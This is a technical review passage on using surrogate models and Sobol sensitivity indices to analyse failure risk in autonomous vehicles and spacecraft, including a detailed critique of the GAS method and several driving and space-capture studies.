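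Each direct evaluation took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 4 microseconds for the network in most scenarios. At those speeds, the 16,384 evaluations for one scenario take about two and a half minutes directly and less than a tenth of a second with the network. Labelling all the evaluations in the 35 training scenarios directly would take nearly an hour and a half, so the surrogate saves time overall only if engineers reuse it many times.

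Mäkelburg and colleagues also used a fast approximation but avoided its bias. They ran the exact calculation and a crude geometric one on the same small sample, then ran the crude one alone on a very large sample. They used the difference between the two crude averages to correct the exact average for how unrepresentative the small sample was. The crude method systematically overestimated the probability, but its errors had a correlation of about 0.94 with those of the exact method, enough to cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 8 to 11. The pick-freeze numerator is also an average, so a vehicle surrogate could be used in the same way there.

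### A sharp failure boundary

The unsafe-event indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. A smooth surrogate turns this jump into a slope, which changes the indices. Suppose again that the vehicle fails when speed and heading are both in their top 10 per cent. If we replace each input by its rank, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, we can calculate the best possible polynomial surrogates exactly:

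| Surrogate | Terms | Variance explained | First-order index of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 3 | 10 | 32% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Degree 5 | 21 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Degree 10 | 66 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| True indicator | – | 100% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The degree-3 surrogate more than doubles the first-order indices. Failures occur only in one corner of the input space, but the surrogate smooths them into a gradual increase in predicted failure, so each input appears to matter on its own. Coefficients fitted to real runs would be worse, because 500 random runs contain only about five failures.

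Fitting the surrogate to the safety margin and then applying the threshold often avoids the problem. The unsteered robot's final distance from the centreline is a linear function of its two starting errors, so three runs determine it exactly. For the event after 0.44 m, checking whether the surrogate's distance exceeds 0.228 m gives the correct values of 0.13 for each first-order index and 0.87 for each total index. A second-degree polynomial fitted directly to the yes-or-no outcome explains only 49 per cent of its variance and gives first-order indices of 0.25 and total indices of 0.75, however many runs the engineer uses.

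A surrogate can fit the margin well overall and still misclassify runs near the threshold. Suppose the margin is normally distributed, 1 per cent of runs fail, and the surrogate explains 99 per cent of the variance with independent, normally distributed errors. It would then miss about 9 per cent of the failures and classify a slightly larger number of safe runs as failures. Errors far from the threshold do no harm, so further runs are most useful at starting states where the predicted margin is close to zero.

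The margin can itself jump, for instance when a small change in starting speed determines whether a car's automatic braking switches on. One smooth surrogate would blur this jump too. If the simulator records whether the brakes came on, the engineer can fit one surrogate to the runs with braking and another to those without, then use a classifier, a model that predicts categories, to select the surrogate for each new starting state. The polynomials in each region are no longer orthonormal over the whole input distribution, so the engineer has to apply pick-freeze to the combined model instead of calculating the indices directly from the polynomial coefficients.

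A classifier can also predict failure directly, which helps when the simulator doesn't give a meaningful margin. Most classifiers produce a probability. If the simulator is deterministic, the engineer should convert that probability to 0 or 1 before computing the indices, because otherwise it blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If the same starting state sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't, the engineer can use the probability itself as the output, and it may vary smoothly. Mäkelburg and colleagues fitted their surrogate to such probabilities, each the average of 1,000 yes-or-no results. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a classifier's quality when failures are rare, since a classifier that never predicts failure is 99 per cent accurate if 1 per cent of runs fail.

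None of these remedies helps if the fitting runs miss an isolated cause of failure. If the car crashes only when an input exceeds its 99.9th percentile, and the other runs show no sign of this, 500 random runs have a 61 per cent chance of containing no crash. In that case, the surrogate would give that input an index of zero.

### Fits that fail without warning

Errors in direct estimates often show up as negative values or as first-order indices that add up to more than 1. Errors in indices computed from polynomial coefficients never show up this way, because these indices are ratios of sums of squared coefficients. They always lie between 0 and 1, and the complete set always adds up to 1, however poor the fit is.

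For example, the robot's squared distance has no first-degree terms, so its best first-degree surrogate is a constant with zero variance, and the Sobol indices are undefined. Regression on a few random runs would still return small, arbitrary coefficients, and their squares would divide all of the surrogate's variance between distance and heading in arbitrary proportions.

Equal indices for all inputs are a warning sign that the surrogate's coefficients may be mostly noise. A degree-3 polynomial expansion in 15 inputs has 815 terms besides the constant. Each input appears in 136 of them, including three in which it appears alone. If the coefficients were noise of equal size, every input would have a first-order index of about 0.004 and a total index of about 0.17. This result could be correct for a function that depends on all its inputs in the same way, but it is badly wrong if a few inputs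 dominate the output and the rest are negligible.

The error on the fitting runs doesn't reveal such a failure, because a regression with as many terms as runs can match every output exactly and still predict new runs badly. Test runs kept out of the fit do reveal it. The engineer can also compare the surrogate's variance with that of the simulator's outputs. In the speed and heading example, the degree-3 surrogate has less than a third of the true variance, which is reason enough to reject its indices.

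## GAS: a surrogate of a whole vehicle, tested on five systems

In the crop-row robot simulation, taking and processing camera images uses more than 99 per cent of the computing time, so a surrogate for the robot's motion alone would save almost none of it. GAS ("GPC for Autonomous Vehicle Systems") therefore models perception, control and motion together. GPC is generalized polynomial chaos, another name for the polynomial expansions described earlier. Joshi and colleagues posted a preprint on GAS in August 2022, revised it in July 2023, and presented the final version in October 2024 at ISSRE, a conference on software reliability.

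### A statistical stand-in for the camera

The robot's neural network can give many different answers for the same true heading and distance, depending on the crop and the light. GAS learns the distribution of these answers and then samples from it instead of making pictures:

1. It places an 11 × 11 grid over the safe rectangle of headings and distances, which gives 121 true states.
2. At each of them, the simulator takes 350 pictures with randomly drawn crops and lighting, for a total of 42,350.
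3. The neural network estimates heading and distance from every picture, and GAS records the mean and covariance of the estimates at each grid point.
4. Polynomial regression extends those means and covariances to all the states in between.

Joshi and colleagues call the result a perception model. Suppose the robot's true heading is 0.10 radians and its true distance is 5 cm. The perception model might predict that the network's estimates have means of 0.08 radians and 4 cm, with standard deviations of 0.03 radians and 1 cm and no correlation. GAS draws two numbers from a standard normal distribution, say 1 and −2. The perceived heading is then 0.08 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.11 radians, and the perceived distance is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 cm. The controller steers using these values, but the robot moves from its true state.

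This only works if the distribution of errors is roughly right, but the pictures don't have to look real. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites a study of automated emergency braking that similarly found photorealistic simulation may not be essential if the perception errors have realistic distributions.

GAS assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Joshi and colleagues based this assumption on the network's output for real crop images and checked it with standard normality tests. They say other distributions would also work, as long as their parameters vary smoothly with the true state.

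Assuming that perception errors are normally distributed is risky because it can hide rare, large errors. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes measurement noise, bounded bias and random jumps as three common kinds of perception error. The GAS perception model can represent noise and a bias that depends on the state, but not jumps. Suppose the network's error normally has a standard deviation of 1 cm, but one picture in 100 produces an error of 10 cm to the left or right. A normal distribution with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 1.4 cm, so a 10 cm error is seven standard deviations from the mean and would practically never occur in the surrogate.

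Other recent methods avoid the normal distribution. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also treats the perceived state as the true one plus an unknown error, but it bounds the error from data using conformal prediction, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. It then checks whether any state the vehicle can reach is unsafe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the sensor with a generative model that produces an observation from the true state and a random code. The controller still receives an observation, so this surrogate replaces less of the vehicle's software than the one in GAS.

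### One polynomial for each time step

With the perception model in place, one step of the robot's simulation has only four inputs: heading, distance and the two random numbers. GAS approximates each output of this step by a fourth-degree polynomial in those inputs. This polynomial has 70 terms, of which one is a constant, 16 contain a single input and 53 are products of two or more inputs.

GAS finds the coefficients by quadrature. A full grid with five values of each input has 625 points, enough to recover any fourth-degree polynomial exactly. Without the camera, evaluating the step at so few points is quick, and building the polynomials for the robot took 1.4 seconds.

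GAS simulates a whole run by feeding the new heading and distance back into the polynomials 100 times, each time with two fresh random numbers. A run that leaves the safe rectangle stops and counts as a failure.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the surrogate's output distribution converges to that of the original vehicle as the grid, the number of pictures and the degrees of the polynomials grow. The proof assumes that perception errors are normally distributed, with a mean and covariance that vary smoothly with the state, and that control and motion are differentiable. It doesn't establish how accurate a fourth-degree polynomial is. Real controllers aren't differentiable where they switch modes, although a short time step limits the resulting error.

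The fit also gives errors the least weight where safety depends most on accuracy. Polynomial chaos minimises the squared error weighted by the probability density of the inputs. For the robot, the edges of the safe rectangle lie three standard deviations from the centre, so the same error counts about 90 times less at an edge than at the centre.

### Switching between control modes

Polynomials are continuous and can't represent a category such as a control mode, so GAS uses several polynomials and a classifier. The aircraft in the tests use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues an advisory at each step. Each advisory depends on the previous one, so the previous advisory is part of the aircraft's state.

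GAS fits a separate surrogate for each possible previous advisory. At each step, the matching surrogate calculates the aircraft's new position and heading, and a decision tree predicts the new advisory, which determines the surrogate for the next step. One wrong prediction by the tree can therefore send the simulated aircraft on a different path for the rest of the encounter.

### The five test systems

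| System | Perception | Control | Safe while |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop robot | Two ResNet-18 networks | Skid steering | Within 30° and 0.228 m of the centreline |
| Cart on a straight path | LaneNet | Pure pursuit | Within 15° and 1.2 m of the centreline |
| Cart on a circular path, radius 100 m | LaneNet | Pure pursuit | As for the straight path |
| Aircraft with lookup table | Exact state | ACAS Xu table | At least 152 m from the other aircraft |
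| Aircraft with neural network | Exact state | Network trained to replace the table | At least 152 m from the other aircraft |

ResNet-18 is a standard image-recognition network, and LaneNet finds lane markings. A pure pursuit controller steers towards a point a short way ahead on the path. The carts' pictures contained up to two other carts, up to two pedestrians and skid marks that obscured the lane markings, and the light ranged from midday to dusk. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses LaneNet in a similar lane-keeping example, but its aim is to correct the network's errors while the vehicle drives.

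The aircraft receive their exact state, so only the three ground vehicles test the perception model. All of their test pictures came from simulators.

### How well the surrogates predicted failures

For each system, Joshi and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of the original and 10,000 of the surrogate. They used a t-test at each of the 100 time steps to check whether the two gave the same probability that the vehicle had stayed safe so far. The difference was not significant at 97 steps for the straight path, 98 for the circular path, 99 for the crop robot and all 100 for both aircraft. The root-mean-square difference in probability was between 0.001 and 0.007. When Joshi and colleagues extended the ground vehicles' runs to 500 steps, the probabilities still agreed.

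These results are good, but the t-test can't detect small differences. If 5 per cent of the vehicles have failed, the test can detect only differences of about 1.4 percentage points or more with samples of this size, so a surrogate with a failure rate of 4 or 6 per cent would usually pass. The 100 tests also aren't independent, because they use the same vehicles at successive moments.

The distributions of the states agreed less well. After 100 steps, the carts on the straight path were on average 16 cm from the centreline in the surrogate and 8 cm in the original. At one time step, the share of carts below a certain distance from the centreline differed by 41 percentage points between the two models. Joshi and colleagues explain that the carts settle at slightly different positions in the two models, near the middle of the path, where they are safe. During the early steps, when more carts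 were in danger, the largest difference was 15 points.

In the lookup-table case, the original and the surrogate sometimes turned in opposite directions to avoid an aircraft approaching head-on. The two turns were equally good, so the probability of staying safe hardly changed, but the average final heading was −0.54 radians in the original and 0.63 in the surrogate.

Differences like these matter more for Sobol indices than for the failure rate. On the straight path, the final distance had a standard deviation of 9 cm in the surrogate and 12 cm in the original, so the surrogate had little more than half the variance. For the aircraft with the neural network, the variance of the final downrange distance was more than twice as large in the surrogate as in the original. Sobol indices computed for the final state from the surrogate would therefore be shares of a quite different total variance.

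Joshi and colleagues also tried other surrogates. Polynomials fitted by ordinary regression passed an average of 98.2 of the 100 t-tests, almost the same as the 98.8 for polynomial chaos. Neural networks passed only 47.8, but they had about as many parameters as the polynomials, which is very few for a neural network, so this result is weak evidence about neural surrogates of a normal size.

### Where the time goes

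| System | Original simulation | GAS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop robot | 19.5 hours | 8.5 hours | 2.3 |
| Cart, straight path | 6.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.1 |
| Cart, circular path | 6.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.1 |
| Aircraft, table | 8.0 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 7.3 |
| Aircraft, neural network | 10.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 8.9 |

GAS was 3.7 times faster on average (the geometric mean of the five speed-ups). The speed-ups on the aircraft raise that average considerably, although GAS saved less than ten seconds on each aircraft.

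For the ground vehicles, the speed-up is roughly the ratio of the number of pictures each method needs. The original simulation needs up to 100,000 pictures for 1,000 runs of 100 steps, while GAS needs 42,350 to build its perception model, regardless of the number of runs. For only 400 runs of the robot, the original simulator would therefore be faster. For 10,000 runs, it would take about eight days, while GAS would still take 8.5 hours.

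Fewer pictures may be enough, since either a 9 × 9 grid or 225 pictures per point instead of 350 gave nearly the same accuracy. A 7 × 7 grid or 100 pictures per point increased the error for all three ground vehicles. Combining the 9 × 9 grid with 225 pictures per point would cut the robot's picture-taking to less than four hours, but Joshi and colleagues varied only one setting at a time.

GAS saves the most time when engineers change the vehicle repeatedly. The perception model doesn't depend on the controller, so engineers can reuse it after changing the steering software or the motion model and repeat the analysis within seconds. If they change the camera or its neural network, they have to take the pictures again. They may also need new pictures if the vehicle will operate in different surroundings, but they can keep any old ones that still apply.

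Extra state variables would make the surrogate harder to build. The polynomial would grow from 70 terms with four inputs to 495 with eight. Joshi and colleagues suggest dropping some interactions, or skipping the polynomial and using the simulation with the perception model directly. Neither option reduces the number of pictures needed. With three state variables that affect what the camera sees, a grid with 11 values of each would need about 466,000 pictures, which would take the robot four days. With four such variables, it would take six weeks. Regression doesn't require a full grid, so a scattered sample of states could reduce the number of pictures.

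### The sensitivity results

Joshi and colleagues calculated first-order indices for two outputs, the state after a single time step and the change in state during that step. In both cases the inputs are the values at the start of the step. They compared the GAS polynomials with a baseline that used the same perception model but calculated control and motion directly.

They estimated the indices by pick-freeze, using a million samples for both models, because in trials with 10,000 to 10 million samples the estimates needed about a million to converge. For the polynomials, they also calculated the indices analytically, by working out the conditional expectations as polynomials and taking their variance.

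| System | Largest difference, next state | Largest difference, change in state | Baseline time | GAS, pick-freeze | GAS, analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop robot | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 9.5 s | 6.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Cart, straight path | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 9.7 s | 6.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Cart, circular path | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 9.8 s | 6.2 s | 11.3 s |
| Aircraft, table | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 5.2 s | 5.6 s | 3.3 s |
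| Aircraft, neural network | 0.00002 | 0.061 | 4.8 s | 5.3 s | 3.1 s |

The indices for the next state agree almost perfectly, but matching them is an easy test because a vehicle barely moves in one step. For the unsteered robot at 1 m/s, even a surrogate in which the robot never moved would give starting distance an index of 100 per cent instead of 95.

The polynomials were less accurate for the change in state, where the largest differences were between 13 and 3,000 times as big. The maximum, 0.061, was for the aircraft with the neural network. An error that size could reverse the order of two inputs whose indices differ by less than about 0.12. For the other four systems, the polynomials were accurate enough for almost any ranking.

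The differences also leave out most of the sampling error. With a million samples, an index near zero has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.002, so two independent analyses would seldom agree to within 0.00003. The two models must have used the same random starting states, so most of the error cancelled. Joshi and colleagues' code documentation is consistent with this, because it counts the time to create one set of samples towards both analyses. A single analysis with the surrogate would still have an uncertainty of up to 0.002 from pick-freeze.

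The speed-up of 1.4 is an average that uses only the faster GAS method for each system. Pick-freeze on the polynomials was faster than the baseline for the ground vehicles but slightly slower for the aircraft. The analytical method was about 1.5 times as fast as the baseline for the aircraft but slower for the ground vehicles. Using the same method for all five systems would have given a speed-up of about 10 per cent with pick-freeze and almost none with the analytical method.

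The published times don't quite match the published speed-ups for the ground vehicles. For the crop robot, times of 9.5 and 6.2 seconds give a speed-up of 1.5, but Joshi and colleagues report 1.3. Their figure would be right if the 6.2 seconds left out the 1.4 seconds spent building the polynomials, but according to the code's documentation, that time is already included.

Calculating the first-order and total indices directly from the 70 squared polynomial coefficients would have been simpler than either method and could have been faster. This works if the analysis uses the same input distribution as the fit. Analyzing the robot would then take little more than the 1.4 seconds needed to build the polynomials.

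### The saving over the original simulator

GAS saves much more time over the original simulator than the measured speed-up indicates, because the baseline, unlike the original simulator, takes no pictures. The comparison also leaves out the 8.5 hours spent taking pictures for the robot's perception model, which both GAS and the baseline need.

By a rough estimate, running pick-freeze on the robot's original simulator would take about 24 days. The simulator took 19.5 hours for 100,000 steps, or about 0.7 seconds each. With a base sample size of a million, pick-freeze needs a million evaluations plus another million for each of the two state variables, or three million in total. GAS needs 8.5 hours and a few seconds, so it would be nearly 70 times as fast.

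Almost all of that saving comes from the perception model. Once that model is built, the polynomials reduce the remaining calculation from 9.5 seconds to 6.2. An engineer who wanted only these indices could leave out the polynomials with little loss of speed.

Joshi and colleagues didn't compare the indices with those of the original simulator. They considered this impossible because the original takes crops and lighting as inputs, while the surrogate takes random numbers. But the first-order index of heading can be estimated on both models, since it requires only pairs of runs with the same heading and all other inputs redrawn, whatever those inputs are. A base sample size of 10,000 would take about six hours on the original simulator and give each index to within about 0.02. Without such a check, the results show that the polynomials preserve the indices of the simplified vehicle, but not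 that the perception model preserves those of the original.

### From one step to a whole run

Joshi and colleagues describe their analysis as measuring sensitivity "to initial state perturbations", but the indices cover a single time step, which lasts 0.1 seconds for the robot. They show which variables affect the next state, but not which starting errors lead to a collision several seconds later. They are also first-order, so they leave out interactions.

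The surrogate could also be used to find how the robot's starting heading and distance affect safety over a whole run, with little extra computation. The output could be whether the robot ever left the safe rectangle, or how close it came to the edge. With a base sample size of 10,000, the first-order and total indices of the two inputs need 40,000 runs. At 100 steps per run, that is 4 million evaluations of the polynomials, roughly as many as the one-step analysis used. Joshi and colleagues report no such indices, and errors that hardly matter in one step could distort them.

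One source of such errors is that GAS draws perception errors with new random numbers at every step, so successive errors are independent apart from any bias that depends on the state. In a field, the crop and the light stay much the same for the whole run. If the neural network tends to misjudge young corn in one direction, the error persists and keeps pushing the robot the same way. The average of 100 independent errors has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single error, but averaging doesn't reduce a persistent error. The surrogate could therefore attribute too much of the variance to the starting state and too little to perception.

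*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids this mixing by building a separate statistical model of perception for each environmental condition. GAS could do the same with one perception model for each crop and growth stage, and the condition would become another input with its own Sobol index. But each model would need enough pictures of its own, which would use up much of the time saved.

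The surrogate is also limited because Joshi and colleagues train the perception model only on states inside the safe rectangle. It can show that a robot has left the rectangle, but it can't reliably predict what happens afterwards. Detecting the exit is enough to compute the indices of the unsafe event. Computing a safety margin that measures how far the robot went into the crops would require training on pictures from unsafe states as well.

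## Results from driving, spacecraft and other vehicle studies

Joshi and colleagues computed their indices for a single time step. Other studies cover whole runs, but many vary the settings of a driver or controller instead of the initial conditions.

### Catching a rocket stage with a net

Liu, Boonrath and colleagues (2025) vary an initial state in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Space Debris Capture with Active Tether-Net Systems*. They simulate a satellite that throws a net around a spent rocket stage, a spinning cylinder 11 m long and 3.9 m across. The net flies freely for 15 seconds. Thrusters at its corners then steer it towards the target for up to 10 seconds, and a winch pulls the net shut.

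The inputs are the target's initial coordinates relative to the net. The sideways offsets X and Y range from −9 to 9 m and the distance Z from 40 to 60 m, all with uniform distributions. The outputs are the fuel used and a capture quality index:

J = 0.1·(relative error in volume) + 0.1·(relative error in surface area) + 0.8·(distance between centres)/(1.95 m)

The errors compare the shape of the closed net with that of the target, whose radius is 1.95 m. A lower index is better, and a successful capture has an index below 2.5. A net that ends up 20 m away scores more than 8, so a few bad misses can dominate the variance. A failed capture is the nearest thing to an unsafe event in this study, although it isn't an accident.

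Liu and colleagues compared a controller that uses the same thrust in every run with a neural network that sets the thrust according to the target's state. The network was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In a third case, the target stays in one place but the network receives a position with errors of up to 4.8 m in each coordinate, so the inputs analyzed are perception errors instead of initial states. Each case took 2,500 runs, with N = 500. At 6 to 15 minutes per run, each case would take 10 to 26 days on a single computer.

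Each cell shows the first-order index, then the total index:

| Controller and output | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thrust, capture quality | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.01 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.46 |
| Fixed thrust, fuel | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.00 / 0.94 | 0.07 / 0.36 |
| Neural network, capture quality | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.93 |
| Neural network, fuel | 0.09 / 0.34 | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.76 / 0.88 |
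| Network with position errors, capture quality | 0.16 / 0.86 | 0.12 / 0.85 | 0.06 / 0.38 |
| Network with position errors, fuel | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.08 | 1.03 / 0.99 |

With fixed thrust, the sideways offsets X and Y affect capture quality almost entirely through interactions. Neither explains more than 1 per cent of the variance alone, but together they explain 54 per cent (1 minus the total index of Z).

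The network changed the ranking for fuel use, putting Z first. With fixed thrust, fuel use depends mainly on whether the net misses, because after a miss the thrusters keep burning until the time limit. The network captured the target in 88 per cent of runs, so the main remaining difference was how far the net had to fly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wider range of Z may also have contributed, but that range is 20 m, compared with 18 m for X and Y. If Z's effect is linear, the wider range would raise its contribution to the variance by only 23 per cent.

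They also conclude that position had little effect on capture quality when the network was in control. The total indices of 0.86 to 1.00 are consistent with this, because they are shares of a variance that may be small.

The estimates are too rough for finer comparisons. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and set negative estimates to zero. With N = 500, the confidence interval for an index near zero has a half-width of about 0.09 even in ordinary cases, and extreme misses make it wider. Some results are also inconsistent. For fuel with fixed thrust, X and Z together can explain only 1 − 0.94 = 6 per cent of the variance, yet the estimate for X alone is 21 per cent.

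A simple model also suggests that the first-order indices for fuel, 0.21 for X and 0.00 for Y, are too low. Fuel use with fixed thrust rises once either offset exceeds about 5 m. If fuel use had only two values, low when both offsets are within 5 m and high otherwise, X and Y would each have a first-order index of 0.36.

To save time, Liu and colleagues also replaced the simulator with neural networks, which completed 20,000 runs in about 5 seconds. The resulting indices were much worse, probably because the networks didn't predict the capture accurately enough. A local method based on derivatives needed only four simulator runs. Its mean and variance for fuel were close to those from 1,000 random runs, but its values for capture quality with fixed thrust were far off because those results are heavily skewed.

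### Other spacecraft and aircraft

astro-tools' *Sobol sensitivity indices*, a software example from 2026, varies the errors with which a spacecraft leaves its first orbit. The craft coasts for 600 seconds and then fires its engine to gain 1 km/s. The coasting time has a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and each of the three components of the velocity change has one of 5 m/s. The output is the distance from the average arrival point, which measures accuracy, not safety.

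Coasting time has a first-order index of 0.97 ± 0.36 and a total index of 1.00 ± 0.23. The intervals are wide because N is only 64 (640 runs in total). Coasting time still clearly ranks first, since the other three total indices are all below 0.002, with half-widths below 0.001. These small total indices also limit the interactions, because an interaction can't exceed the total index of either input. For example, the interaction between coasting time and the first velocity component is estimated at 0.05 ± 0.54, but that component's total index is only about 0.00005.

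*Demisability and survivability sensitivity to design-for-demise techniques* (2019) used a much larger base sample of 2,000 to study spacecraft designed to burn up on re-entry, partly to find parameters that later studies could ignore. With second-order indices included, a base sample of this size requires 24,000 runs for five inputs. *A Stochastic Switched Optimal Control Approach to Formation Mission Design* (2024) varied the departure delays of two airliners that fly part of their routes in formation. Its outputs were the position and timing of each flight along its route, so it also had no safety outcome.

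### Starting speed in a traffic jam

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In one scenario, another road user partly blocks the car's lane. The car has three sensor channels and brakes once two of them have triggered. Its speed at impact is

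v_crash = √(v0² − 2·a·d)

where v0 is its initial speed, a is its deceleration of 7 m/s² and d is the distance left when braking starts. If the value under the root is negative, the car stops in time. With 15 m left, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops, but one travelling at 60 km/h hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

The output was the probability of an injury at or above the second of three severity levels. It averaged 0.000056 ± 0.000011 over 100,000 random runs. The scenario occurs about once every 50 hours, so this is roughly one such injury per million hours, about ten times the rate allowed for the whole system. Werling and colleagues caution that they gave up some realism in their examples, particularly in the numbers.

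They then plotted injury probability against the inputs and saw that initial speed dominated the risk. Faster cars detected the obstacle at shorter distances, braked later and needed more room to stop. More accurate control of the car seemed unlikely to reduce the risk much. They did not compute Sobol indices for this scenario, although they recommend variance-based methods when there are too many variables to inspect by eye. Ordinary Sobol indices would have been hard to interpret because initial speed and detection distance are correlated.

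The plots led Werling and colleagues to limit the car's speed relative to neighbouring lanes. Fleet data had shown that vehicles were intruding because of congestion in the next lane, and a lower speed limit for the whole system would have made it available too rarely. They used a local sensitivity analysis to choose a relative speed limit that kept the risk within budget.

### Lane changes

Khatun, Litagin and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles*, used Sobol indices to decide in which order to narrow the ranges of a test scenario. An automated car moves into the left lane of a motorway, ahead of a faster or slower vehicle. The output is the time to collision, a common measure of how close two vehicles are to crashing. Three of the four inputs describe the starting situation, and the fourth is the duration of the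 manoeuvre. With uniform distributions and N = 10,000, the analysis took 60,000 runs. The indices below come from Jansen's formulas:

| Input | Range tested | First-order index | Total index | Range judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 100–160 km/h | 0.15 | 0.86 | 100–160 km/h |
| Speed of the vehicle behind | 120–160 km/h | 0.10 | 0.83 | 120–145 km/h |
| Gap | 0–80 m | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 64–80 m |
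| Duration of lane change | 1–3 s | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 1–3 s |

The input with the highest index kept its whole range, while the gap lost four fifths of its range despite having a total index near zero. Ranking the inputs by their contribution to variance in the time to collision was therefore a poor guide to which starting values were safe.

The gap's total index is also surprisingly low. If the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and the two are independent, the index must be at least Var(gap)/E[gap²]. For a gap uniform between 0 and 80 m, this minimum is 533/2,133, or 0.25. The index may be low because the simulator records a very large time whenever the vehicle behind isn't catching up. The two speeds would then account for nearly all the variance by determining which runs get that value, including many safe ones.

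Khatun and colleagues repeated the analysis with drone measurements of traffic on a German motorway. These didn't include the duration, so three inputs remained, and the largest analysis took 50,000 runs. The speed of the vehicle behind now ranked first, with a first-order index of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the automated car's speed. But the Janon–Monod formula gave 0.06 and −0.02 from the same runs. The different distribution may explain the change in ranking, but the indices are unreliable because the formulas disagree so much. Real speeds and gaps are also often correlated, while pick-freeze combines values from different rows as if they were independent. Khatun and colleagues left verifying their safe ranges to future work.

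*ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (Schubert, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses derivatives instead of Sobol indices to study a lane change. (ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which a system may drive.) The inputs were properties such as the car's mass and the grip of the road, and the outputs were the car's turning rate and its forward and sideways speeds. The sum of 12 normalised derivatives grew with speed and sideways acceleration. An analysis on a dry road would have missed the sharp rise in this sum when the friction coefficient fell to 0.4 or below, which happened because the controller was reaching its limits and steering abruptly.

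### Driver and controller settings

Hefele's traffic simulations varied up to 28 driver settings but started every driver at 171 km/h, and their output was speed, not a safety outcome. They are still useful because one scenario is simple enough to check by hand.

In that scenario, drivers' desired speeds were uniformly distributed between 80 and 160 km/h, and their tolerance for exceeding the 100 km/h limit was uniformly distributed between 0 and 36 km/h. If each driver settles at the lower of their desired speed and the limit plus their tolerance, the exact first-order and total indices of the tolerance are 0.16 and 0.27. Hefele estimated about 0.17 and 0.27. With all 28 inputs, 20 random seeds and N = 512, the standard design takes about 307,000 runs. A second analysis with four inputs and N = 1,024 gave similar indices with narrower intervals.

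The emergency-braking scenario, in which reaction time acted almost entirely through interactions, resembles an initial-state study. Most drivers had reached their desired speed after about 12 seconds, before they began to brake, so the desired speed was effectively the starting speed for the braking manoeuvre.

Le Maitre and Prorok (2020), in *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, found no interactions between inputs. They simulated autonomous cars at a motorway junction, and their inputs were the amounts by which 11 controller settings varied from car to car. The outputs were traffic throughput and two indirect measures of safety and comfort, the rate of lane changes and the average acceleration. Crashes would have been a poor output because the car-following model is designed to avoid them.

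With 36,000 sampled points, variation in target speed had a first-order index of about 0.95 ± 0.06 for each output. The intervals for all the other indices included zero. Le Maitre and Prorok then repeated the analysis without variation in target speed, in case that variation had hidden weaker effects. The other indices were still indistinguishable from zero, although a one-at-a-time analysis had suggested that three of the other settings mattered slightly.

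### Outdated data in a platoon

In *Stale Data Analysis in Intelligent Transportation Platooning Models*, Holt and Calhoun studied vehicles that follow one another 20 m apart and exchange data by radio. If the connection fails, a vehicle uses the last values it received. They simulated four vehicles and froze the first follower's velocity signal for 10 seconds. That vehicle's position error reached ten times its normal value before the controller corrected it, and the vehicles further back had smaller errors.

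Holt and Calhoun also computed first-order indices for two vehicles to find which signals need the most protection. The inputs were the current values of seven state variables and two signals that set the leader's speed, and the outputs were the next values of the seven state variables. Most state variables had an index of 1 for their own next value. They attribute this to feedback control, but any system that changes little in one step would show the same pattern, as the crop-row robot does. The two speed signals each had an index of 0.45 for the leader's acceleration and about 0.33 for the follower's throttle.

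The model is linear, so the coefficients and input variances would have given the indices without any simulation. The indices may also overstate the influence of the two speed signals on the leader's acceleration, where their coefficients are 0.51 and −0.50. If the signals normally rise and fall together, their effects nearly cancel, but independent sampling removes this cancellation.

Holt and Calhoun recommend protecting the two speed signals. They could have tested this by freezing each signal in turn, but they report freezing only the velocity signal. They also cut the analysis from 21 inputs to 9, which reduced the computing time from an estimated several weeks to a few hours. Some indices still hadn't converged.

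### Learned controllers

The cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth, is a standard test for learned controllers. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two controllers, one trained on a simplified linear model and the other on a more detailed model of a laboratory cart. As with the tether net, the ranking depended on the controller as well as the machine. Friction on the cart ranked fifth among the model's parameters with the first controller and ninth with the second.

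That study and *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) both used derivatives to approximate total indices at lower cost. For independent inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the known upper bound is

ST_i ≤ E[(∂f/∂X_i)²] / (π²·Var(Y))

If Y = X1, the squared derivative is 1 and the variance is 1/12, so the bound is 12/π² ≈ 1.22, while the true index is 1. A low bound shows that an input is unimportant, but the bounds can rank inputs differently from the indices. The method also fails for an unsafe-event indicator, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump.

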